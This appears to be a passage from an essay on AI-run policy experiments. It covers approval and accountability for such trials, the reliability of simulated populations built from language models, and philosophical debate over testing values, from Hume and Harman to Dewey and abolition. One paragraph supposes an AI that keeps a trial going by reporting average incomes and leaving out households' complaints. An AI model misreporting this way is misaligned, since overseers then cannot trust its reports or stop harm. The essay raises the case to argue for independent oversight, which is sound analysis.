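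Reviewing 5,000 trials at 10 hours each would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 people, and officials would be tempted to approve them in bulk. The Zurich researchers had reportedly used a rule that let them apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each one. They then changed their method without a new review. An AI that redesigned its policies after every round would make such changes constantly.

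A legislature could instead approve a range of policies. For example, it might allow any work bonus between $50 and $200 a month, provided the basic payment never fell below a fixed floor, and require a new vote for anything else. This would also address authority, because the AI would be acting for the legislature. An AI has no right to rule, so on MacKay and Chakrabarti's account it may experiment without consent only on behalf of an institution that has that right.

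Formal approval means little if the officials who give it can't understand what they are approving. Tacchetti and colleagues note that policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, while the decisions of large neural networks are often hard to interpret. One remedy, used in Democratic AI, was giving the system no memory, which made its payout rule easier to describe. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that a system trained on votes leaves out deliberation and political representation, and say that AI-designed policies are not ready for real use in areas such as wealth redistribution.

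Current law leaves gaps. The American rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A trial of welfare rules would count as research if the AI ran it to learn how households respond to incentives in general, but might not if the AI ran it only to improve one state's programme. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not cover an AI that openly assigned districts to different benefit rules.

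Someone must also be accountable for the harm the trials do. In Zurich, the university said the researchers were responsible for the project, but declined to identify them. If an AI ran the trials, its developer and the agency using it would be two more parties who could blame others. The AI can't pay compensation itself or be voted out of office, so the law would have to name a responsible institution before the trials began.

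Victims would struggle to prove their cases even then. In the previous section's example, a policy doubled the risk of losing one's home. If the policy saved nobody's home, half of the people who lost theirs under it would have lost it anyway, and no experiment can show which half. A court that required each family to prove that the policy caused its loss might compensate none of them. A fund that paid every family that lost its home would be fairer, although half of its money would go to families the policy had not harmed.

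People cannot refuse a law, but a government can give them more choice during a trial than usual. In another part of the Nairobi study, company staff visited tenants to explain the unpaid bills, and only 2 of 893 refused the visit. More people would probably refuse a policy that cost them money. If 10 per cent of districts rejected the work rule, the AI could still compare all the districts assigned to it with all those assigned to the flat rule. An effect of $1,000 in the districts that accepted would then appear as an average of $900 across all the districts assigned to the work rule. This estimate would be less precise but still free of selection bias. If many more districts refused, the AI would learn little about the rule's effects, but it would learn that people didn't want the rule.

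The government should also be able to stop a trial early, and it should not rely only on the AI for information about when to do so. An AI that wanted to finish its experiment could report average incomes and leave out the complaints. A separate office could collect complaints directly from households and have the power to suspend the trial. It would sometimes suspend a good policy because of a bad month, so it would need a quick way to restart one. Some harms would still outlast the trial, since a child who left school because of the work rule might not return when the rule ended.

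## Can simulated people take the place of real ones?

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* that experiments on real societies are often too expensive, illegal or immoral, and that a computer model avoids all three problems. An experiment on simulated people can't make a real child leave school, and an AI running one wouldn't have to wait six weeks to learn whether one person had found a job. But these advantages matter little unless the simulated people respond to a policy as real people would.

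### An economy of builders and gatherers

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), an AI planner sets taxes for a small simulated economy. Four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Building a house uses one unit each of wood and stone and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. An agent's welfare rises with its coins and falls with the work it does, and each extra coin adds less welfare than the one before.

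At the start of each tax year, the planner chooses a rate from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 5, for each of seven income brackets. That allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules. At the end of the year, the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents.

The agents use reinforcement learning to increase their own welfare under the current taxes, while the planner uses it to increase a measure of social welfare. This makes training unstable, because a planner that evaluates a tax before the agents have adjusted to it will misjudge its effects. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the welfare penalty for work gradually, then exposed the agents to random taxes, and only later let the planner start optimizing.

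In one version, the planner maximizes productivity (the total number of coins) multiplied by equality, which is 1 if all agents have the same number of coins and 0 if one agent has them all. Suppose four agents have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Productivity is 100 and equality is 0.4, so the score is 40. If a tax left them with 15, 15, 15 and 45, productivity would fall to 90, but equality would rise to 0.67 and the score to 60.

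Zheng and colleagues compared the AI planner with a free market without taxes, a version of the 2018 American federal income tax, and a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The planner had the highest score in all six versions of the economy, although in one its lead over the American tax was not statistically significant. In the main version, it scored 12 per cent higher than Saez's formula with four agents and 8.6 per cent higher with ten.

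The simulation also produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. Skilled agents became builders and bought materials from the others, and high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. When the planner raised the tax on the best builder, that agent bought less wood and stone, and the poorest agents' incomes fell. An advantage of simulating a whole economy is that it can show effects like this, which a trial that changed taxes for a few people could miss.

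However, the designers fixed much in advance, including the brackets, the equal sharing of revenue, the agents' skills and the cost of each kind of work. Agents could not hide income, and they cared only about coins and effort. The designers adjusted skills and labour costs until incomes roughly matched the American distribution, but they did not check the agents' behaviour against real people's. They say the results are not ready for use in real policy. Their assumption that everyone rationally pursues their own interest is especially risky. In Democratic AI, the rule trained on "rational" virtual players lost to the one trained on virtual players that imitated people.

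### Populations made from language models

A language model can simulate people without anyone specifying what those people want. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who goes to church, and asks it to answer a question as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a simulated sample. To estimate the effect of a message, the researcher compares the answers with and without it. The same simulated nurse can answer under both conditions, which is impossible with a real nurse.

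In an early study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on Americans. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

The same year, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) based simulated people on real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer as that person. On a standard social survey, the model matched 69 per cent of participants' answers. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves.

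In a later version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park and colleagues report 83 per cent for agents built from interviews and 74 per cent for agents given only basic demographic facts, a difference of nine percentage points.

Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the people and their simulated versions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones, but this overstates how closely they matched. Correlation ignores scale, and every simulated effect was too large. In one experiment, the simulated effect was 2.97 standard deviations, while the real one was 0.33. Another experiment had a far larger effect than the rest, and the correlation across the remaining four is about 0.75.

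In the published version of the Hewitt team's study, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the simulations ranked effects well, even in studies that were not public when the model was trained, but they too systematically overestimated the effects' size. Their predictions correlated less strongly with the actual results in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, but still about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

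### Tests on new questions and on minorities

A model may reproduce the results of a famous experiment because they were in its training data. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which controlled for this problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) avoided it by running 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They gave a language model each participant's earlier answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting "digital twin" with the person.

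The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answer to a question was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from surveying ten people. Twins built from all 500 answers were no closer to people's real answers than twins built from 14 demographic facts, though they captured differences between people somewhat better.

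These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the two teams measured different things. A model can match many of one person's answers while knowing little about that person, because most people agree more strongly that parents should love their children than that taxes should double. Peng and colleagues instead compared different people's answers to the same question, which is a harder test and more relevant when a policy helps some people and hurts others.

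Simulated samples also misrepresent minorities. In one survey, white Americans were 20 percentage points more likely than Black Americans to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), seven of eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles and 60 to 69 per cent in the models. An AI could therefore overlook a real racial difference and exaggerate a political one in the same simulation, and no single correction would fix both.

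A simulated population can answer surveys realistically and still give a wrong estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a policy from 50 to 52 per cent. A simulation that puts support at 40 per cent without the leaflet and 42 per cent with it is ten points too low both times but gets the effect right. One that puts support at 49 and 53 per cent is only one point off each time but doubles the effect.

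Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual responses almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But their errors in estimating average effects were twice as large, at about 9 percentage points compared with 4.4. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that made individual responses most realistic, these errors grew in 8 of 9 cases.

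The models did worst on behaviour. Real people's belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with what they did about it, but in one model's simulation the correlation was 0.39. That error would matter for the work rule, because parents who say they would take a night shift may not take one. The three models were small and are now dated, so current ones may do better.

Newer models are not necessarily better at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it behave less like people. Training on experimental data can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on data from 210 past experiments, which made its answers align 36 per cent better with people's in studies it had not seen.

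### A simulated social network

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated people to design a policy as well as predict its effects. It models a social network with up to 1,000 users, each run by a small language model trained on real users' posts and actions. The simulated users post, reply, like, and follow or unfollow one another. The policy is the platform's rule for recommending posts, and one aim is to get people who disagree to talk without insulting each other.

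When the platform shows a post to a user, the reward is

$$r = \frac{|s_1-s_2|}{2}\; h\; \max(0,\,1-4\tau),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the author's and the reader's views on a scale from −1 to 1, $h$ is a weight for the kind of reaction, and $\tau$ is the reaction's toxicity from 0 to 1. A polite reply to someone with the opposite view earns the most. A reply with a toxicity of 0.25 or more earns nothing.

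PolicySim treats each pairing of a post with a user as one arm of a bandit. One neural network predicts the reward for each pairing, and a second estimates how much too low that prediction is. The system recommends the pairings with the highest sum of the two, which gives little-tried pairings a chance, much as random draws do in Thompson sampling.

In a simulated debate about anti-abortion legislation, the share of interactions between people with opposing views rose from 4 to 56 per cent, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In a separate test, the system limited who saw certain posts and cut the share of misinformation from 40 to 24 per cent.

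Huang and colleagues validated the simulated users mainly by checking whether they behaved like real ones. The simulated users chose the same kind of action as their real counterparts about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent before training and 36 per cent for random choices. Their posts also resembled real posts. But Huang and colleagues tested the optimized policy only inside the simulation, so they did not show that real users would respond to the new recommendations the same way. Li and Ji's results suggest that realistic posts are weak evidence that they would.

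The new policy also moved the average simulated user from a neutral position (0.01) to one clearly in favour of anti-abortion legislation (0.38), which the reward did not account for. If a real platform shifted public opinion that far while trying to make debate more civil, many people would consider it a serious harm. The reward is also based on the assumption that contact between opponents is good, although Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and others that found seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

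### Screening, predicting and replacing

An AI could use simulated people to choose which ideas to test, to predict a policy's effect, or to replace a trial. The evidence is strongest for choosing which ideas to test, where a mistake wastes a trial or loses a good idea but does not directly impose a bad policy on anyone.

Simulations can help planners notice problems early. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12,278 people at a university graduation ceremony and let five emergency planners change exits, announcements and threats as the crowd reacted. The planners found weaknesses in their plans that they had not recognised before. The researchers present the system as an aid to reasoning, not a way to forecast what a crowd will do. A planner who notices a blocked exit in the simulation can check the real one, whether or not the simulated crowd was realistic.

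Simulations can also search more combinations of policies than real trials could. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) considers 31 possible measures against political manipulation by AI, which can be combined in about two billion ways. Its algorithm keeps and recombines the packages that score best. This could help with Gaus's problem that some reforms work only together. But the scores come from a language model that rates the harm in short stories about each package, so they reflect how much harm people would *think* a package prevents. Barnett and colleagues say such simulations should never replace decision-makers.

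Screening works badly if the AI keeps every idea that has a significant effect in simulation. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions between causes. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* reports that between 68 and 83 per cent of null results in people became significant in synthetic data. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas work, and a simulation passes 76 per cent of those and 68 per cent of the rest. About 15 good ideas and 54 bad ones would pass, so 22 per cent of the ideas that pass would work, compared with 20 per cent of ideas chosen at random. The AI would do better to rank ideas by predicted effect and test the top few.

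A model may not need simulated people to predict a study's results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models researchers' preregistered study plans and asked for the results directly. The main sample has 1,459 forecasts about 36 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended, almost all reporting randomized trials. On the most recent papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about half that of always predicting zero.

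Part of that error comes from chance in the trials themselves. Removing it leaves a mean squared error of 0.0145. A trial that splits $n$ people evenly has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, so we can ask how large a trial would be equally accurate:

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{0.0145} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 276.$$

A forecast that costs almost nothing is therefore about as informative, on average, as a trial of 276 people. Adding people makes a trial more accurate, but asking Astra again produces nearly the same forecast, with the same mistakes.

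The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For all but the oldest, the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of results contained between 75 and 83 per cent. An AI could run trials where these ranges are widest.

Vivalt's sample favours studies with detailed plans and results that are easy to match to those plans. The results of such studies may be easier to predict than those of most policies. A few papers whose results were forecast very badly account for much of the error, and a real trial is most valuable in such cases. Even a perfect forecast of a small trial would be no better a guide to a national programme than the trial itself.

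The evidence does not support replacing trials with simulations when a mistake would do serious harm. Skipping the trial of the work rule would protect families in 100 districts, but if the simulation were wrong, the whole country would get a harmful rule. Simulation makes more sense when a real trial is impossible, as with a national constitution, but then nobody could check the answer before adopting the policy.

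A model's predictions can instead reduce the number of people a real trial needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) examines ways to do this. In a simple version, the model predicts each participant's outcome from information collected before the lottery. The researchers subtract a suitable fraction of that prediction from the real outcome, then compare the groups on what is left. The lottery keeps the comparison fair even if the predictions are poor.

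If the predictions correlate at $r$ with the real outcomes, the number of people the trial needs for the same precision falls by a fraction $r^2$. With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, the reduction would be only 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be 36 per cent, which could spare many people from a harmful policy.

### Harms and values that nobody put in

The welfare of Zheng's agents depends only on coins and work. The simulated economy has no children, so it could not show whether a tax that pushed parents into night shifts harmed their children's schooling. The agents' tax avoidance shows that a simulation can surprise its designers, but only with consequences of the rules they gave it, however long it runs.

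Language models contain far more. A simulated parent might well bring up night shifts and missed homework, because real parents have written about both. Such a population could point out harms that the designers overlooked, and an AI should ask it to. But the simulated parent only repeats or recombines what the model has learned. It cannot report an effect that nobody has yet experienced or written about, unless that effect can be inferred from what the model has learned.

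A language model trained on everything written before the Cambridge-Somerville study began would probably have learned that a friendly adult keeps boys out of trouble, and its simulated boys would have praised their counsellors, as many of the real ones did. If the programme harmed the boys, the simulation would not have shown it. McCord found signs of harm only because there were records of the real participants' lives as men.

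The same limit applies to values. People who live under a new arrangement may come to care about something they had never considered, such as a kind of privacy that no earlier technology threatened. A simulated person cannot have that experience for them. The model can include the new concern only after real people have expressed it, or if its designers thought of it first.

A capable model could still use what it knows to deduce a harm it hasn't encountered. It might work out that cash transfers can hurt the recipients' neighbours, as they did in the Philippines, but it could argue just as plausibly that they help, as they did in Kenya. It would need facts about the particular villages to know which to expect.

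## Can an experiment test a value, or only the means to it?

Suppose that, after a year under the work rule, many parents tell the AI that they have come to care a lot about being at home in the evening. The AI could change its scoring so that evenings at home count alongside income. The ambitious claim depends on this kind of change. But people can care about things that are not worth much, so the AI needs some reason to treat the parents' new concern as a discovery and not just a change in their tastes.

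### From "is" to "ought"

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. An essay in Boston Review points out that a dropped stone falls without any obligation to do so, and the rest of nature seems equally free of obligations.

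The AI's recommendation depends on a step of this kind:

1. The work rule raises average household income by $1,000.
2. A government ought to adopt whichever rule gives the higher average income.
3. So the government ought to adopt the work rule.

The trial supports the first statement. Without the second, the third doesn't follow, and a larger trial would only make the first more certain.

Hume's gap does not by itself rule out testing a value. Science has a gap too, since no number of observations logically guarantees a general law. Scientists accept a theory because it explains what they observe better than its rivals do, and perhaps people could accept a moral principle for the same reason. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in the 1970s that they can't. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his argument is not the simple one that observation shows only what happened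 and never what should happen.

### Harman's cat and Sturgeon's reply

Harman begins *Ethics and observation* with the principle that, given a choice between one person dying and five people dying, we should choose the one death. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth with worse injuries should save the five, which fits the principle. But the principle also implies that a doctor should kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. Almost everyone rejects that, so the principle seems to fail. Harman points out that this test compares the principle with our feelings about imagined cases, and he asks whether we could also test it against the world.

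If you turned a corner and saw children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you would see at once that this was wrong. Harman accepts this judgment as an observation, because all observation depends on what the observer already believes. Even to see that a cat is burning, you need to know something about cats and fire.

He then compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes a real proton, which caused the trail. If her training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain your thought about the cat, we need to mention the children, the petrol and your moral upbringing, but adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing more.

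Mathematics does better on this test, even though nobody can see the number 12. Physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Harman thinks we never need a purely moral assumption to explain what we observe.

If Harman is right, the AI's surveys would be evidence about the people who answer them, not about fairness. Suppose 80 per cent of people in the work-rule districts call the rule unfair. The AI could explain their answers by their incomes, their upbringing and what they have read, and it would expect the same answers whether or not the rule was unfair.

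Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”*, a handout from the same course, sets out his test. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same had the assumption been false. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and you would not have thought that they were doing wrong. By this test, the wrongness of what they did is relevant to explaining your belief that it was wrong.

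Sturgeon makes a similar claim about slavery. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021), he thought slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. He thought this helped to explain why strong opposition arose mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America, although slavery existed throughout the New World.

Harman could answer that Sturgeon has changed too much. If the cat, the fire and the pain stayed the same and only the wrongness were taken away, you would presumably still think the act wrong. Sturgeon concedes this, but points out that it requires us to imagine that our basic moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. If a physicist's basic beliefs were wildly mistaken, and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she had seen a proton, so physics fails this version of the test as well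 as ethics.

The dispute is now about whether wrongness explains anything beyond the ordinary facts that make an act wrong. The suffering of enslaved people could explain the growth of the movement against slavery without any mention of injustice. Sturgeon thinks we cannot separate the suffering from the injustice, because the injustice consisted of inflicting that suffering. Sinclair argues that moral explanations cannot settle the larger disagreement anyway, because even expressivists, who think moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts, can make sense of such explanations.

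Sturgeon's reply would not be enough for the AI even if it succeeded. Someone who hates children might think they were up to no good whatever they did, and Sturgeon accepts that wrongness would then play no part in explaining the judgment. Moral reactions are useful evidence only when they come from people whose moral outlook is roughly sound, and many slave owners looked at their plantations every day without seeing anything wrong.

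Harman's own view leaves open a way for experiments to measure goodness. Facts about the average American don't explain what any one American does, but we have plenty of evidence for them because they summarise facts about individuals. If "good" is also shorthand for some set of ordinary facts, the AI could measure those facts once it knew which ones they were.

### Dewey's test of a value

On Dewey's view, a value judgment is a prediction that if we do something, we will value the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up this kind of prediction as "try it, you'll like it". We test the prediction by doing the thing and seeing whether we value the results.

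The encyclopedia's example is a woman who loves ice cream but cannot digest lactose. Her liking is what Dewey calls a valuing, a tendency to go for something without necessarily thinking about it. When she connects her stomach aches with the ice cream, she starts to evaluate, or ask whether she should value it. She could give up ice cream, take pills or buy a lactose-free brand. She judges the lactose-free brand to be best and tries it, and if it tastes awful, her judgment was wrong.

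An obvious objection is that she has tested only a means, because her goal of having a treat that wouldn't hurt her never changed. Dewey replies that people don't fully understand or settle their goals until they see what the goals involve. For example, a man who usually wants a cheap, hard-wearing suit needs one for job interviews. When he thinks about how he will use it, he gives style more weight than he ever has before, instead of applying a formula he had fixed before he came to the shop.

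The AI could revise its formula in the same way. It might start by counting only income, then learn from the trial that families had given up their evenings to earn the extra $1,000, and that many now thought the money wasn't worth it. That finding would change the scoring in step 4, so it would be about more than means.

The man in the shop still relies on other things he values, such as getting a better job. Dewey accepts that at any moment some valuings must guide the decision without being questioned, though each can be questioned later. An AI could follow this advice by revising one part of its scoring at a time, but it would need to trust the rest in the meantime.

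### Being valued and being valuable

A more serious objection is that Dewey's test reveals what people value, which may not be what is valuable. People can come to prefer an arrangement because they are used to it. Suppose a lottery gives one town free public nurseries and another town payments for parents who stay at home. Beforehand, people in both towns rate each arrangement at 5 out of 10. Two years later, each town rates its own arrangement at 8 and the other town's at 4. Each town now prefers the arrangement it was given, so the AI still can't tell from the ratings which one is better.

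The AI could swap the arrangements for another two years. If people in both towns then preferred the nurseries, that would be some evidence for the nurseries, because everyone would have tried both. If people in each town preferred whatever they had at the time, the AI would have learned mainly that people adapt to what they have.

A follower of Dewey would say that the first rating is only the start of the test. People also have to consider the wider consequences of what they like, including its effects on others and on their own characters. According to the encyclopedia, the good for Dewey is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. A slave owner's satisfaction with slavery fails this test, because it lasts only as long as he ignores what slavery does to the people he owns.

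This answer works well against someone who has overlooked a consequence, but less well against someone who knows all the consequences and doesn't care about some of the people they affect. Wide sympathies are a value, and no trial result will force a person to adopt them. Dewey could propose that we try out narrow and wide sympathies and see which works better, but people with narrow sympathies would judge that trial by its effects on themselves. His method can therefore improve the values of people who already share some concern for one another, but it seems unable to create that concern where there is none.

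### The test that John Stuart Mill failed

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, finds an example of such a test in Mill's own life. Mill's father brought him up to promote the greatest happiness as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham understood it. Bentham held that pleasures differ in amount but that no kind is higher than another. At the age of 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Reading poetry helped him recover.

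On Anderson's reading, Mill had lived by Bentham's conception of the good and found that it failed. It implied that his life should have been satisfying and could not explain why it wasn't. He came to believe that some pleasures are higher because they involve recognising something excellent, such as beauty or nobility. This conception explained what his upbringing had neglected and gave him a way to recover. Anderson compares ideas such as nobility to the theoretical terms of science. Nobody observes nobility directly, but a theory that includes it may make better sense of a life than one without it.

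This is weak evidence. Mill was one man with an unusually demanding father, and his upbringing may have hurt him more than the theory did. People also tend to change their philosophy when they are at their lowest, and many would have felt better soon anyway, just as road deaths in Connecticut would probably have fallen after a record year.

An AI could follow thousands of people who took up different ways of life, which would help with the small sample size. But it could not randomly assign beliefs. It could pay people to behave like followers of Bentham, but they might do so without believing him, and then their disappointment would not be evidence against his view. A satisfaction score would also have missed much of what Mill learned. It would have shown a bad year followed by a better one, but not his new idea of what had been missing.

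### What free labour was supposed to prove

Anderson has since applied the same approach to whole societies. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how we can tell whether a change in social norms is progress without assuming the answer we prefer. She proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms by correcting a bias or learning from experiments in living, we have reason to think the new norms are better. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she applies this to what people owe one another, using the abolition of slavery as her main example.

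Moral argument had not settled the debate over slavery. Its defenders could accept the Golden Rule and dispute how it applied to black people. They also predicted that emancipation would ruin the economy. As Fuerstein explains in *Democratic Experiments*, many people expected freed slaves to work only enough to survive, largely because they believed black people were lazy by nature.

Britain's abolition of slavery took effect in 1834, and contemporaries called it an experiment. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes how it began in Jamaica. Before becoming free, the former slaves had to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years, depending on their occupation, under the supervision of paid magistrates. Officials meant this period to turn them into wage workers. The people involved had different ideas about what the experiment was testing.

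| Group | What they took the experiment to test | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Planters | Whether estates could get enough labour without slavery | Steady output from a workforce they controlled |
| British officials | Whether former slaves would learn to work for wages | An orderly change from slave to wage labour |
| White abolitionists | Whether free people would work hard without force | A hard-working, religious peasantry |
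| Freed people | What freedom would amount to in daily life | Control over their own work, land and families |

After full emancipation, many freed people left the plantations, and plantation output fell sharply. History in Focus reports that this disappointed the abolitionists as well as the planters. The abolitionists blamed the planters and the government, and did not admit that their expectations had been unrealistic.

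*The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) studies 14 sugar colonies in the British West Indies from 1838 to 1913. At first, planters used their power over the legislature, courts and police to stop freed people from making a living elsewhere, which kept plantation wages low. As sugar prices fell, planters had less to gain from coercion and invested less in it, and wages rose.

Plantation output was therefore a poor test of whether freed people would work. A man who leaves a badly paid job cutting cane to grow food on his own plot may be working harder than before, but the planter's accounts show only the loss of his labour. Fuerstein summarises Anderson as saying that emancipation proved wages could motivate people enough. That seems right only if we also count work outside the plantations.

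The American experiments had a similar mixture of aims. In November 1861, Union forces captured the Sea Islands of South Carolina, and the planters fled. Parten's *The Port Royal Experiment* reports that the former slaves began farming plots they had surveyed themselves. A government agent, Edward Pierce, wrote to the Treasury in February 1862 that they were willing to work as free people. According to the National Park Service's *Labor Reforms of the Port Royal Experiment*, his report also covered nearly 200 abandoned plantations and described almost all as potentially strong investments for the government. Officials therefore had a financial interest in the result.

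After the American Civil War, Northern Republicans hoped that free labour would let former slaves become independent landowners. Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery* calls this the key test of their ideology. Southern planters, however, saw emancipation as a crisis of labour control. If a family refused a plantation contract, a planter could see idleness where a Republican might see a step towards owning a farm.

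In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them. An abolitionist could think that a man was free once nobody owned him and he had a wage contract, but freed people knew what it was like to sign a contract with the only employer in reach, where the employer's friends ran the court. In Jamaica they resisted the apprenticeship, and it ended in 1838, two years early for field workers. If officials alone had interpreted this resistance, they could have recorded it as a failure to learn the habits of free labour, when the freed people were objecting that the labour was not yet free.

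Black people's part in the experiment also helped correct racist beliefs about them, though Anderson says the correction was only partial. This is her strongest example of moral learning, because the belief that black people would not work without force was false. But it also looks the most like an ordinary test of facts, and slavery would have been wrong even if abolition had bankrupted every plantation.

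The change in what people meant by freedom is closer to a test of a value. Freed people already wanted freedom, and they and others learned what freedom required by living without slavery. But the evidence comes from a few societies with no comparison group, and someone who cared only about sugar exports would not consider the change an improvement.

Fuerstein thinks such experiments also educate people's feelings. Slavery allowed only shallow and degrading relationships between owners and slaves, so white people had little chance to learn what mattered to black people. He finds the same pattern with same-sex marriage in the United States, where broad support came only after major victories in courts and legislatures. More couples could then live openly as families, and their neighbours got to know them. Debate beforehand was less effective, he argues, because the existing arrangement had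 partly shaped people's reactions to the proposal. An AI that surveyed people before a trial would face the same problem.

But a new arrangement shapes people's feelings too, and the AI would need a reason to trust the later feelings more. Under slavery, an owner could punish slaves for saying what they thought, so his opinions seldom met opposition. Opinions deserve more trust when the people they concern can answer back and leave. That rule would also count against a new arrangement that silenced its critics, so it doesn't assume that newer opinions are better.

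### The price of a moral experiment

*Moral Experiments* (Rio Popper and Hänni, 2023) argues that people should sometimes act in order to learn what is right. Suppose Alice asks what you think of her unflattering new dress. You would usually lie, but this time you tell her the truth. As you predicted, she is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes. You learned nothing new about Alice, but you may find that telling the truth felt right and that you should do it more often.

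Imagining the conversation might not have taught you this. Popper and Hänni cite an experiment in which people who believed they could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others were more willing to do so than people who only considered the dilemma in theory. Real choices also bring up considerations that people leave out when they invent a case. For example, you might notice for the first time that Alice would rather have your trust than your compliments.

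Moral knowledge gained early is useful for longer. In an example adapted from theirs, someone is equally unsure whether animals matter morally, and each day tosses a coin to decide whether to eat meat. If animals matter, a day without meat is worth 100 and a day with it is worth 0. If they don't, the figures are 100 and 200. Tossing a coin yields 50 a day on average in the first case and 150 in the second, while someone who knew the truth would get 100 or 200. Learning the truth is therefore worth 50 a day either way, or 500,000 to someone with 10,000 days left and 5,000 to someone with 100. (Popper and Hänni's draft puts the gain at 100 a day, which is twice what their figures imply.)

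A real test of whether an act is wrong may involve doing wrong. If you are already sure that the act is permissible, trying it can teach you little about whether it is. The test is informative only if there is a fair chance that the act will turn out to be wrong, and if it does, you will already have done it. Popper and Hänni call this "local immorality" and think that it is often worth accepting.

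Their opponents object that the experimenter uses one person to benefit others who come later. Popper and Hänni reply that someone who never experiments will also do harm through ignorance, and that people can reduce the problem by taking on roles in which hard choices arise naturally. Both replies work best for small matters between people who can forgive each other. Alice can tell you that you were unkind, and you can apologise. A government that tested a demeaning benefit rule in 100 districts would wrong far more people, most of whom could not refuse.

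Popper and Hänni suggest that ethics reviews should count the moral information an experiment might yield. This could be reasonable if reviewers also asked whether anyone seriously doubted the answer. The researchers who ran the Zurich experiment on Reddit learned how strongly people object to bots that pose as rape survivors, which they could have found out by asking people.

Repetition also helps less than it does in an ordinary trial. Popper and Hänni concede that moral intuitions may share the same bias, in which case ten experiments tell us less than ten independent ones would. The formula that reduced 8,812 Kenyan pupils to about 550 applies here too. If the errors in any two people's moral reactions have a correlation of 0.1, a million reactions are worth only about

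$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 999{,}999 \times 0.1} \approx 10$$

independent ones. The AI would do better to look for people whose errors were likely to differ, such as those who gained from the policy and those who lost.

### An AI that doesn't live under the rule

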